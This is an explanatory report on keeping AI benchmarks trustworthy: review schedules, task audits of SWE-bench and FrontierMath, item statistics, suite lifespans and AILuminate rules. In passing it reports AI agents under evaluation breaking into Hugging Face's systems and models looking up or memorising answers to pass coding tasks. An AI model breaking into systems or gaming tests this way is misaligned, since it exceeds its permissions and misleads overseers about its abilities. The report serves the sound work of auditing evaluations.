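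The best systems' scores had also risen quickly, from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering over 100 fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models might help someone make chemical, biological or similar weapons, though they could not show that the models were dangerous in this way. A policymaker relying on the January report would not have known about these developments.

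The next full edition came out on 3 February 2026. It had 220 pages, 1,451 references and over 100 expert authors, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British think tank. The Key Update gave policymakers the news about four months earlier, which is a modest gain for a document meant to inform legislation but longer than the gap between some successive AI models.

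The first Key Update was shorter than the full report and covered only capabilities and their implications for risks. Bengio and colleagues write that it kept the full report's standards, expert input and backing from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. That backing gives an update political weight, but it is little evidence of how closely anyone checked individual claims.

A short publication cycle also favours test scores, which are available within days of a model's release, over evidence of effects on employment or productivity, which take years to appear. Bengio and colleagues are careful to report that effects on the labour market as a whole were limited, that evidence on productivity was mixed, and that models succeeded less than 40% of the time in tests such as simulated customer service. Even so, writers who publish every few months will have many more new scores to report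 than new studies of the economy. If the tests are flawed, readers of a quick update will be among the first to be misled.

### The UN panel's reporting cycle

The United Nations faced the same question when it set up its own scientific panel on AI. In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the terms, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a faster cycle. It recommended four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each, on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and the UN's development goals.

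Each group would meet every two weeks, publish a report halfway through the year and update it six months later. It could also write ad hoc reports on urgent topics in less than six months, and its chair would have the final say on the topics. The groups would release drafts as soon as they had approved them, then consult a central expert committee before publishing final versions.

That committee would combine the groups' work into an annual report, timed for the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance. This would save time, because the committee could start writing from the half-year reports. The final stage would be slower, because a council of 40 governments would approve the annual report and could change its wording by a two-thirds vote.

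In August 2025 the UN chose a simpler arrangement for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel's 40 experts three-year terms, which they serve in a personal capacity. They must produce one summary report a year and can add thematic briefs when they consider them necessary. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views. The panel can set up working groups, but they are not required to publish every six months. According to the panel's *FAQ*, its findings do not need UN approval.

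The plan therefore guarantees only the annual report and lets the panel decide whether to publish anything faster. It also guarantees little funding, since the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The same people may have to work on both the annual report and any extra briefs. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in 2027, before the first members finish their three years.

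In its first year, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI started late but met its fixed deadline with what it called a preliminary report. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March. Their report was due at the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story, says that a fuller report will follow in 2027. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report is for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

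In the July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) named possible topics for its thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety, how well governance measures work, and the use of AI in sectors such as financial markets. The panel left the list open. That same month, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident changed the order of topics, and the panel's first brief, published on 21 September, covered it and the risk of losing control of AI agents.

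The brief took about ten weeks, which is fast for 40 people from all over the world, and the panel published it as an "advance unedited version" to have it ready for a meeting of world leaders. A panel tied to its list would not have written it. In November, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which also wasn't on the list, summarised the panel's work on what countries need to benefit from AI.

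### Reviews by calendar and reviews by event

The annual report and the September brief represent two ways to decide when to review. A calendar review happens on a set date, while a triggered review follows an event such as an incident, a high score or the arrival of a new kind of model.

Reviews on a fixed schedule are easier to staff than reviews triggered by events, and they do not require anyone to admit to a problem first. They are also better at catching slow changes that no single event would reveal, such as a suite's loss of relevance. However, the scheduled date may fall at a bad time. The first International AI Safety Report appeared just as reasoning models were becoming important, and without the Key Update its readers would have waited a year for a proper account of these models.

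Reviews triggered by an event are timely, but the event also determines what reviewers see. The Hugging Face breach came to the attention of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI because something had gone badly wrong. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for its brief, the panel says it compared the incident with wider research and separated what had happened from what might happen later. These are good precautions, but one incident cannot show how often agents misbehave. To estimate that, reviewers would need a sample of ordinary runs, including those in which nothing went wrong.

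A score threshold is the easiest trigger to write down. A committee might agree to review its suite as soon as any model solves half of the ten hardest tasks. The threshold would have to be low enough to leave time for writing new tasks before the suite saturates and becomes of little use. The rule also works only if someone runs new models on the suite. Models for which METR published no horizon, for instance, could not have triggered a threshold on METR's suite. A threshold also doesn't show whether the suite measures the right thing, since a model can score poorly on tasks that no longer matter.

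A new kind of model is harder to define. Reasoning models would surely have qualified, but a committee that reviewed them in January 2025 would have found very little evidence about their effects. Yet the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its July report that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it.

A committee could deal with this by splitting the review into two stages. When the new kind of model appears, a few members would check whether the existing tests still work on it and list what to measure. The whole committee would then assess the results at the next scheduled review. To notice such models in time, the committee could use something like the OECD's planned monthly survey, which is supposed to show when researchers begin working on abilities that were previously too difficult for AI.

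### An illustrative two-year plan

The following plan is an illustration and does not come from any institution. A committee of twelve reviews one suite of software tasks. Each member gives ten days a year, which makes 240 reviewer-days in total.

| Month | Work | Reviewer-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree on the construct, the triggers and a rota of members on call | 12 |
| 3, 6, 9 | Publish short notes on new results, reported faults and headroom | 18 |
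| 12 | Carry out a full review and decide what to revise | 48 |
| 15, 18, 21 | Publish short notes, as in the first year | 18 |
| 16–17 | Read new and replacement tasks | 36 |
| 24 | Carry out a full review, reconsider the construct and agree on the next plan | 48 |
| Any time | Carry out triggered reviews | 60 |

Three events would trigger a review outside the schedule:

- A model solves at least half of the ten hardest tasks.
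- A developer releases a kind of model that the harness was not designed for.
- Someone gives the committee good evidence of leaked tasks or faulty scoring.

Three members on call would then spend four days each on the problem and report within two weeks. Each review would take 12 reviewer-days, so the reserve would cover five. If the event came less than a month before a full review, the committee would address it in that review instead.

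Suppose that in month 4 a new model solves six of the ten hardest tasks. The three members read the logs of its runs. If it solved the tasks legitimately, the committee warns readers that the suite may soon be unable to distinguish between the best models, and reads the new tasks in month 7 instead of month 16. If the model found the answers online, the committee reports a fault in the test conditions and keeps the original date. Either way, the committee has 48 reviewer-days left for later surprises.

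The committee would need to adjust these numbers to the suite. For example, it could choose a better date for new tasks than month 16 if it had an estimate of the suite's useful life. It should also treat heavy use of the reserve as a warning. If triggered reviews used up all 60 days by the end of the first year, the full reviews would probably be too far apart, and the committee would have good reason to ask for more money or review fewer tasks.

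## Checking the tasks for errors

Much of the work in a review, whether scheduled or prompted by an unexpected event, is reading individual tasks and looking for mistakes. Between February and July 2026, auditors found serious faults in three of the best-known suites for coding and mathematics. Experts had checked every task in two of them before publication.

### Reviewing one task

Two of the three suites derive from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model one report and the code as it stood before a programmer addressed that report. The model writes a change to the code, which must pass every test in a hidden set. Some of these tests check that the change solves the problem, and others check that it breaks nothing else. The programmer's change, called the gold patch, serves as the reference answer.

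OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint can also draw diagrams of a program's parts, and a user had asked for the diagrams to show the types declared in the code. A reviewer could ask five questions about this task.

To check that the request is clear, the reviewer reads only what the model will see and writes down what a solution has to do. The pylint request passes, since an engineer can tell what the user wants. A task from sympy, a mathematics library, fails because its description mentions only one of the three faults in a function that the gold patch fixed and the hidden tests check. OpenAI often saw models fix that fault correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. A description can leave out details that an engineer could settle from the surrounding code,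 so the reviewer needs the code as well as the description.

Next, the reviewer checks the reference answer. For the pylint task, this means running the gold patch and confirming that the diagrams now show the types. For a mathematics problem, a second expert should work out the answer without seeing the reference answer.

The pylint task has a faulty scorer. The gold patch adds a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the request. If a model solves the problem with a function called something else, the tests crash before checking what its code does. A reviewer can catch this by running the tests on several correct solutions that differ from the gold patch. Running them on a few incomplete solutions can also reveal whether the tests are too lenient.

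In mathematics, the proof language Lean removes most of this problem, because a program can check any proof written in it. The remaining risk is that someone mistranslates the question into Lean. For a set of 68 conjectures, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used existing translations for 50 and had an AI system write the other 18. It warns that these may contain errors, since its staff aren't Lean experts.

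The reviewer then looks for ways to pass without the intended skill. A model that saw pylint's code in training could pass the faulty test by remembering the name `get_annotation`. OpenAI found its GPT-5.2 doing something similar on a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which Django version had introduced it.

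Guessing is easier to prevent. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) uses mathematics problems with answers such as large integers, which a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. But a model may find much of the work already done in an existing paper. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint. Reviewers will miss such cases if they read only the logs of failed runs.

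Finally, the reviewer should check whether the comparison with humans is valid. An outside engineer who wrote a good fix for the pylint request would probably fail the tests too, so a human success rate on this task would be as misleading as the model's. The reviewer should ask whether people had the same description, tools and scorer as the model, and whether anyone timed them or only estimated how long they would need. After any repair to the description or scorer, someone has to collect the human results again.

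### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove tasks with faults like these. Three engineers independently judged each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI said at the time that it had to examine the evaluations to avoid under- or overestimating important risks.

Eighteen months later, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by faults in the tasks. It picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

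Reviewers found material faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint task. In another 26, the tests checked for things the task description left out. The remaining seven had other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole suite. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the suite would be 16.4%. Since o3 solved those tasks reliably, their tests evidently accept at least some solutions. They might also accept wrong ones, but an audit of failures can't detect that.

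OpenAI also checked for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the suite, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI mentions no outside check of the audit, but it published worked examples that anyone can compare with the public code.

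### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public. The best pass rate on these public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July 2026, less than five months after recommending the suite, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This group found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the suite). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the suite was broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

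The engineers said the main fault in 9.4% of the suite was tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass, while the agents said this of 4.1%. The Verified audit had no category for this fault.

The 30% could be too low, because OpenAI reports no similar review of the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It could also be somewhat too high, because engineers who knew that a task had been flagged may have tended to find something wrong with it. "Not broken" was never their most common verdict on a flagged task, though a very good filter would also explain this. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

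Others had already found a different problem with SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the suite because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Hyrax (2026), a weaker source because it is a software vendor's blog, describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, but the original score could not have shown this. Neither finding confirms the 30% figure, since both concern cheating rather than faulty tests.

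### FrontierMath

Epoch AI itself found the errors in FrontierMath. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop the suite, and other mathematicians checked every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Besiroglu and colleagues reviewed a random sample of the problems a second time and found that about one in 20 needed correction. Almost a year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the original error rate at 7% and mentioned known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

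In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on its results page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the suite's problems. People then checked the flags. On 12 June, 19 months after the suite's first release, Epoch AI published a second version. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

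Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". After the revision, the ranking of models stayed similar, but all the scores went up, and Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier. Epoch AI mentions no outside check of the revision. Arranging one would be difficult because only 12 of the problems are public.

The errors probably distorted an earlier forecast. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems in the main set had been solved by at least one model, and estimated that unlimited further attempts would raise this to 70% at most. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely out of reach for the models of the time. In fact, about 43% of the main set needed correction or removal, almost exactly the share that no model had solved. These may not all be the same problems, since a model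 can sometimes match the expected answer to a flawed problem, but many of the problems that looked too hard may have been flawed.

The Verified and FrontierMath reviewers worked carefully but still missed most of the errors that later audits found, probably because they had no strong solver's answers to compare with their own. In 2024 the best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, so a failed attempt was almost no evidence of an error in the answer key. By 2026 a strong model's failure was a good reason to look at the problem again. A committee should therefore plan to recheck old tasks as models improve, even if the tasks haven't changed.

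### Why errors matter more near the top

Suppose that a share $e$ of the tasks in a suite is flawed, and that a system passes a share $a$ of the sound tasks and a share $g$ of the flawed ones. Its score is

$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,g$$

Suppose that 10% of the tasks reject correct answers ($e = 0.1$) and, for now, that no system passes any of them ($g = 0$). A system that can do half of the sound tasks scores 45%, and the flawed tasks account for about 18% of its failures. A system that can do 98% of the sound tasks scores 88.2% out of a possible 90%, and the flawed tasks account for about 85% of its failures.

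A system can score above 90% only by passing some of the flawed 10% of tasks, perhaps because it remembers a function's name from training. A system that scores 94% has passed at least four in ten of the flawed tasks. Its three-point lead over a system that scores 91% is not evidence of greater ability.

SWE-bench Pro had reached this stage by the time of its audit. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, the best pass rate of 80.3% included at least ten points from broken tasks. Lenient tests, memorized answers and looked-up answers could each have contributed. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In a single run, those tasks would add 6.2 points to the score, slightly more than the best score had gained over the previous six months.

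Errors in a suite's tasks affect some users more than others. The errors in FrontierMath hardly changed the order of the models, so they mattered little to someone who only wanted to know which model was best, but they badly misled anyone who wanted to know how much mathematics the models could do. Safety decisions usually depend on how much a model can do, and a test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. For dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it.

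### Developers as auditors

OpenAI's models compete on both of the coding suites that it audited. A developer benefits when people stop using tests on which its models do badly and keep using those on which its models lead. Even an honest developer can influence an audit's result by choosing which tasks to examine. The Verified audit covered tasks that OpenAI's own o3 often failed. If o3 solved a task but a rival's model failed it because of a faulty test, the audit would have missed the fault.

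The findings still deserve to be taken seriously. The pylint and sympy faults are plain to anyone who reads the code. OpenAI reported contamination in its own model as well as in its competitors' models, and publicly withdrew advice it had given a few months before. It had also helped make SWE-bench Verified, so the first audit exposed faults in its own earlier work. The individual examples are therefore convincing, but the percentages depend on judgements that outsiders haven't repeated.

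OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI, had access to all 290 problems in the main set and solutions to 237 of them when GPT-5.4 was tested. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the results don't show that access helped, but the samples are too small to rule it out.

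Independent checks are rare even for ordinary scores. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

A standing committee couldn't repeat audits on this scale. Six engineers each reading 138 tasks make 828 reviews. At an assumed hour per review, that is more than 100 working days, about twice what the illustrative two-year plan above allows for a full review. The committee could instead check a random sample drawn from the whole suite, including tasks that models pass. If the members read 60 random tasks and found no faults, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the suite's tasks had faults they would recognise.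 If they found six faulty tasks, the true rate would probably be between 4% and 20%. They would also want to read some tasks that strong models fail, because errors can be found faster that way, but they should leave these extra tasks out of the estimate.

### Publishing results task by task

A committee could choose what to read much better if it knew which models had passed which tasks. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should routinely publish this information, along with the tasks and the models' answers. An overall score alone can't show whether it rose because models improved or because the tasks leaked.

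They borrow two statistics from school testing. A task's difficulty is the average share of the available marks that models earn on it. Its discrimination is the correlation, across models, between the score on that task and the total score on all the others:

$$r_i = \mathrm{corr}\Big(x_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a model's score on task $i$. On a good task, models that do well on the other tasks tend to succeed, so $r_i$ is clearly positive. If $r_i$ is near zero or negative, the task may have an error. For example, if the answer key is wrong, stronger models would give the right answer more often and be marked wrong for it.

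Jiang and colleagues calculated these statistics for 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. One question had a discrimination of 0.84. On two others, models that did well on the rest of the test tended to do worse. They then repeated the analysis with 72 newer models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version that experts had reviewed. Far fewer questions had low or negative discrimination, but some did, so the statistics can flag questions that have passed expert review. Many questions had also become too easy to distinguish the newer models from one another.

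Task-level results can reveal shortcuts too. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,000 questions from a test of simple deduction. In a typical question, Emily is a wolf, wolves are afraid of mice, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. When they grouped the questions by which models usually passed them, the groups largely matched the animal in the correct answer. Some models apparently tended to name certain animals, perhaps because some, such as wolves, are commonly feared, so their scores partly measured that tendency.

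A committee with these data could recalculate the statistics after each major release. It would read the tasks with poor discrimination first. It could also look for tasks that had suddenly become easy while similar ones had not, since their answers might have leaked.

The method is weakest on the hardest tasks. If no model passes a task, its scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. A broken task then looks the same as a very hard one. Having few models is also a problem. With results from only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and ten related models from the same developer provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

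The main drawback of publishing tasks is contamination. Jacovi and colleagues proposed that evaluators stop posting test data in plain text and instead encrypt it or restrict access. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between those who hold the data and everyone else, and that open data would help more researchers detect contamination. But detecting a leak doesn't undo it. SWE-bench Verified was fully public, and OpenAI got Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of one fix from little more than the task's ID. OpenAI recommends password-protecting posted tasks and adding canary strings, unique bits of text that help developers keep the tasks out of their training data.

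Evaluators can avoid part of the conflict, because a task's difficulty and discrimination can be calculated from the scores alone. They could publish a table showing which models passed each numbered task without revealing the tasks. Outsiders could then flag suspicious tasks by number, and committee members bound by confidentiality could read those tasks. The models' answers would also have to stay private, since a correct answer often reveals the question.

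## How long a suite lasts, and how it is replaced

Even a suite with no faulty tasks eventually stops being useful. Models may learn to solve nearly all of its tasks, the tasks may leak, or the skill it measures may stop mattering. Before a committee spends months on a review, it needs to know roughly how long the suite will stay useful and when to start work on the next one.

### The pace of new models

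Epoch AI counts 17 changes of the leading model from February 2024 through June 2026. The median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks. At that rate, a committee that took nine months to approve a suite would see five or six changes of leader before anyone used the suite.

A new leader may be only slightly better than the last, so the count doesn't show how fast a suite becomes too easy. Some suites have quickly gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics suite, lasted 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Some of the rise is due to corrections Epoch AI made to the problems between those dates.

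ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, came out in March 2026, when the best model scored about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the best score in September was 62.7%, on the harness it uses to compare models like for like. A reviewer who saw either suite's opening scores could easily have expected it to last several years.

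METR's time horizon is more helpful for planning because it is measured in units of time, so its growth can be expressed as a doubling time. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. The estimate was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 89-day estimate is based on the fewest models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it.

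### A formula for useful life

Suppose the best model has a horizon of $h_0$ when the committee fixes the suite's specification, and the suite can measure horizons up to a ceiling $c$. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, the best model reaches the ceiling after $L$ months:

$$h_0 \cdot 2^{L/D} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = D\,\log_2 H, \qquad H = \frac{c}{h_0}$$

$H$ is the headroom ratio. A suite whose ceiling is eight times the best current horizon lasts for three doublings of that horizon. This is an inference from METR's trend and assumes the trend continues.

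People can use the suite for only $L - R$ of that time, where $R$ is the review lag from fixing the specification to the first approved use. Nine months is a plausible value for $R$. METR was already working on harder tasks in January 2026 and added them in November, without having to wait for an outside committee.

| Doubling time | Life when $H = 8$ | Left after a nine-month lag | $H$ needed for 12 months of use |
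|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 12 months | 8 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 3 months | about 38 |
| 89 days | just under 9 months | nothing | about 145 |

At the fastest rate, models reach the ceiling about a week before the committee approves the suite.

Adding headroom to a suite takes a lot of human work. The best horizon on METR's suite in January 2026 was 5.3 hours, so a ratio of 38 would require tasks of about 200 hours, or five working weeks. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would take about 12,000 hours, almost five times the human work that went into METR's original suite. An evaluator could use experts' estimates instead, as METR does for most of its long tasks, but then the top of the scale would be based on guesses.

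Shortening the review is often more useful than raising the suite's ceiling. Cutting a month from the review adds a month of use, whatever the doubling time. Doubling the ceiling adds only one doubling time, which is seven months at the slow rate and less than three at the fast one.

### A check on METR's suite

METR's January 2026 suite has already worn out, so it can be used to test the formula. When the suite was released, the best model METR had measured was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 320 minutes. METR calls its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Using that as the ceiling gives a headroom ratio of 3, or about 1.6 doublings. The formula predicts a life of 141 days if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 208 days if it doubles every 131, and 311 days if it doubles every 196.

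METR posted its 16-hour warning on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was 99 days after it released the suite, sooner than even the shortest doubling time implied. But the count should arguably start on 19 December, when Opus 4.5, the best model in January, went on the tracker. That was 140 days before the warning, almost exactly what the formula gives for an 89-day doubling time.

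Such a close match is mostly luck. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the headroom ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.6. With an 89-day doubling time, the formula then gives a range of 35 to 222 days. Even the seven-month doubling time fits what happened if the true value for Opus 4.5 was near the top of its interval.

This suite shows the risk of planning with the longer doubling time, though one suite can't settle which doubling time is right. Someone who planned with the longer one in January would have expected the suite to last until early December, but users had no reliable figure for the strongest models from May until METR's harder tasks arrived about six months later.

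### Where the formula is weak

An error in the doubling time causes an error in the estimate of how long a suite will last. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days. With a headroom ratio of 8 and a lag of nine months, that leaves between one and a half and seven months of use. A committee should plan for the whole range, not only its middle.

Progress also comes in jumps, because developers release models one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5. A suite with a headroom ratio of 2 could therefore last several months or end with the next release. Its estimates also become imprecise before a model reaches the ceiling. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already extended far beyond 16 hours, so someone who needed precise figures would have stopped trusting the suite in February.

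The doubling times come from tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differ widely between fields, so a suite for another field would need its own estimates of $D$ and $H$.

Many suites have no time scale. For example, it makes little sense to ask how many hours a harmful request or a refusal would take a person. For percentage scores, evaluators can only watch the trend and the number of tasks that no model has solved, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that an opening score near zero can give little warning of saturation. The formula also covers only saturation, but a leak can end a suite's useful life at any time.

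Even so, the formula can tell a committee roughly when to start on a replacement. The new suite should be ready when the old one reaches its ceiling, so work should begin while the remaining life still equals the lag. That happens when

$$H = 2^{R/D}$$

With a nine-month lag, this ratio is about 2.4 if the doubling time is seven months, 4.8 if it is four months and 8.4 if it is 89 days. METR's suite started with a ratio of 3, so on either of the faster estimates, METR needed to be working on a successor before the suite came out. METR evidently expected this, since it announced in the same post that it was prioritizing tests for very strong models.

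### How MLCommons renews AILuminate

AILuminate, a safety suite from the engineering consortium MLCommons, is one of the few with written rules for its upkeep. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests how chatbots respond to requests for dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content. The prompts cover 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to bad financial advice. The chatbot answers each prompt once, and a group of specially trained AI models judges whether the answer breaks the suite's rules. People check a small share of the judgements.

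MLCommons grades a chatbot mainly by comparing it with a reference system. "Good" means giving 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating answers as the reference system, and "Poor" means giving more than three times as many. "Excellent" instead requires that fewer than 0.1% of answers be violations, which is fewer than 12 answers on the 12,000 hidden prompts in each language. A handful of mistakes by the judging models could therefore change the grade, so the suite can barely distinguish the safest chatbots from one another.

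#### Who decides

MLCommons has a working group open to anyone, and no appointed committee, for AILuminate. The group makes design decisions, such as which hazards to include, by consensus. Volunteers led the eight teams that built version 1.0, and MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. The group meets every Monday for half an hour, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*.

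An open group can draw on far more people than a committee of fifteen, but it also lets developers help write the test for their own models. Employees of Google and Meta are among the coauthors of the version 1.0 paper, and both companies' models were in the first round of results. Companies that sponsored the work could also choose to have their systems included. The consensus rule makes it hard for one company to push a change through, but it may also let a company hold up a hazard category on which its models do badly.

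MLCommons has tried to keep developers away from the most important part of its test. When it announced new grades in May 2025, it said that no tested model had been exposed to the prompts in advance or had access to the system that judges the answers (MLCommons, 2025). This protects the hidden prompts but not the choice of hazards.

#### Refreshing the prompts

Ghosh and colleagues include a questionnaire that lists about 50 ways a benchmark can go wrong, along with the countermeasures MLCommons has and hasn't adopted. It is a self-assessment, affirmed by two people identified only as Peter and Kurt, but it is unusually frank.

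To guard against leaks, MLCommons withholds the test prompts and periodically adds new ones. It then compares how models do on the new and old prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 10 of 1,000 old prompts and 30 of 1,000 new ones. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance, so the developer may have trained on the old prompts.

But the new prompts might be harder. MLCommons could check this with its control model, OLMo, an older system with public training data. If OLMo also did worse on the new prompts, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

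MLCommons does not search the internet for copies of its hidden prompts or plant canary strings in them. Both precautions take little work compared with writing thousands of prompts, so it is a little surprising that such a careful group left them out.

The questionnaire commits MLCommons to refreshing the prompts but gives no interval. In April 2026, MLCommons (2026) introduced a Prompt Stewardship System that changes how it manages the prompts, including how often it refreshes them. MLCommons calls for quality measures for single prompts and for the whole set, enough contributors to supply varied prompts at the pace the benchmark needs, and documentation that lets others audit the process.

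Finding enough contributors may be the hard part of renewing a suite, judging from MLPerf, the consortium's family of speed tests. Five of the eleven data-centre tests in the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference were new or updated, which MLCommons (2026) called its most significant update to the suite. A co-chair of the working group attributed its size to an unprecedented amount of engineering work from members. Meta and Shopify were among the companies that helped build the new tests. If renewal depends on donated work, it happens when members have time and an interest in the new test, which may not be when the old test needs replacing.

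#### Rules of conduct

A developer can also spoil a safety suite without seeing its hidden prompts. AILuminate's list of hazards is public, so a company could train its chatbot to refuse anything that touches on those topics and leave it just as unsafe elsewhere. MLCommons' rules forbid this and other tricks that raise the grade without making the system correspondingly safer.

MLCommons also requires a developer that publishes a grade to give the version number. Once MLCommons has replaced that version, the developer must prominently declare that the result is "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". The developer may still run the old version for internal work. Scientists may publish new results from it only if they also report results from the latest version. Few other suites have rules for people who quote their scores. Without such a rule, a company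 can keep advertising a flattering grade long after the test has stopped meaning much.

Under the third rule, if a company advertises a grade, the system it sells must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested.

MLCommons checks compliance by technical means and by asking developers for periodic declarations. It can restrict the use of its trademarks, publish corrections or permanently ban a system from the benchmark, even for an accidental violation. These sanctions work best on a company that wants to advertise its grade. A company with a poor grade loses little from a ban, while its customers lose an independent source of information. Banning a widely used chatbot would be a poor way to protect the public, and MLCommons would probably be reluctant to do it.

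#### The versions since 1.0

AILuminate has mostly grown by adding languages and types of attack. Version 1.1 added French on 11 February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Trial results in Chinese followed in May, when MLCommons also announced plans for Hindi. MLCommons then built a related suite that measures how much less safe a chatbot becomes when attacked with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

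The jailbreak suite fell behind schedule. When MLCommons published the draft version 0.5, it planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026 and update it regularly after that. The paper *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) came out in October, at least six months after that quarter ended.

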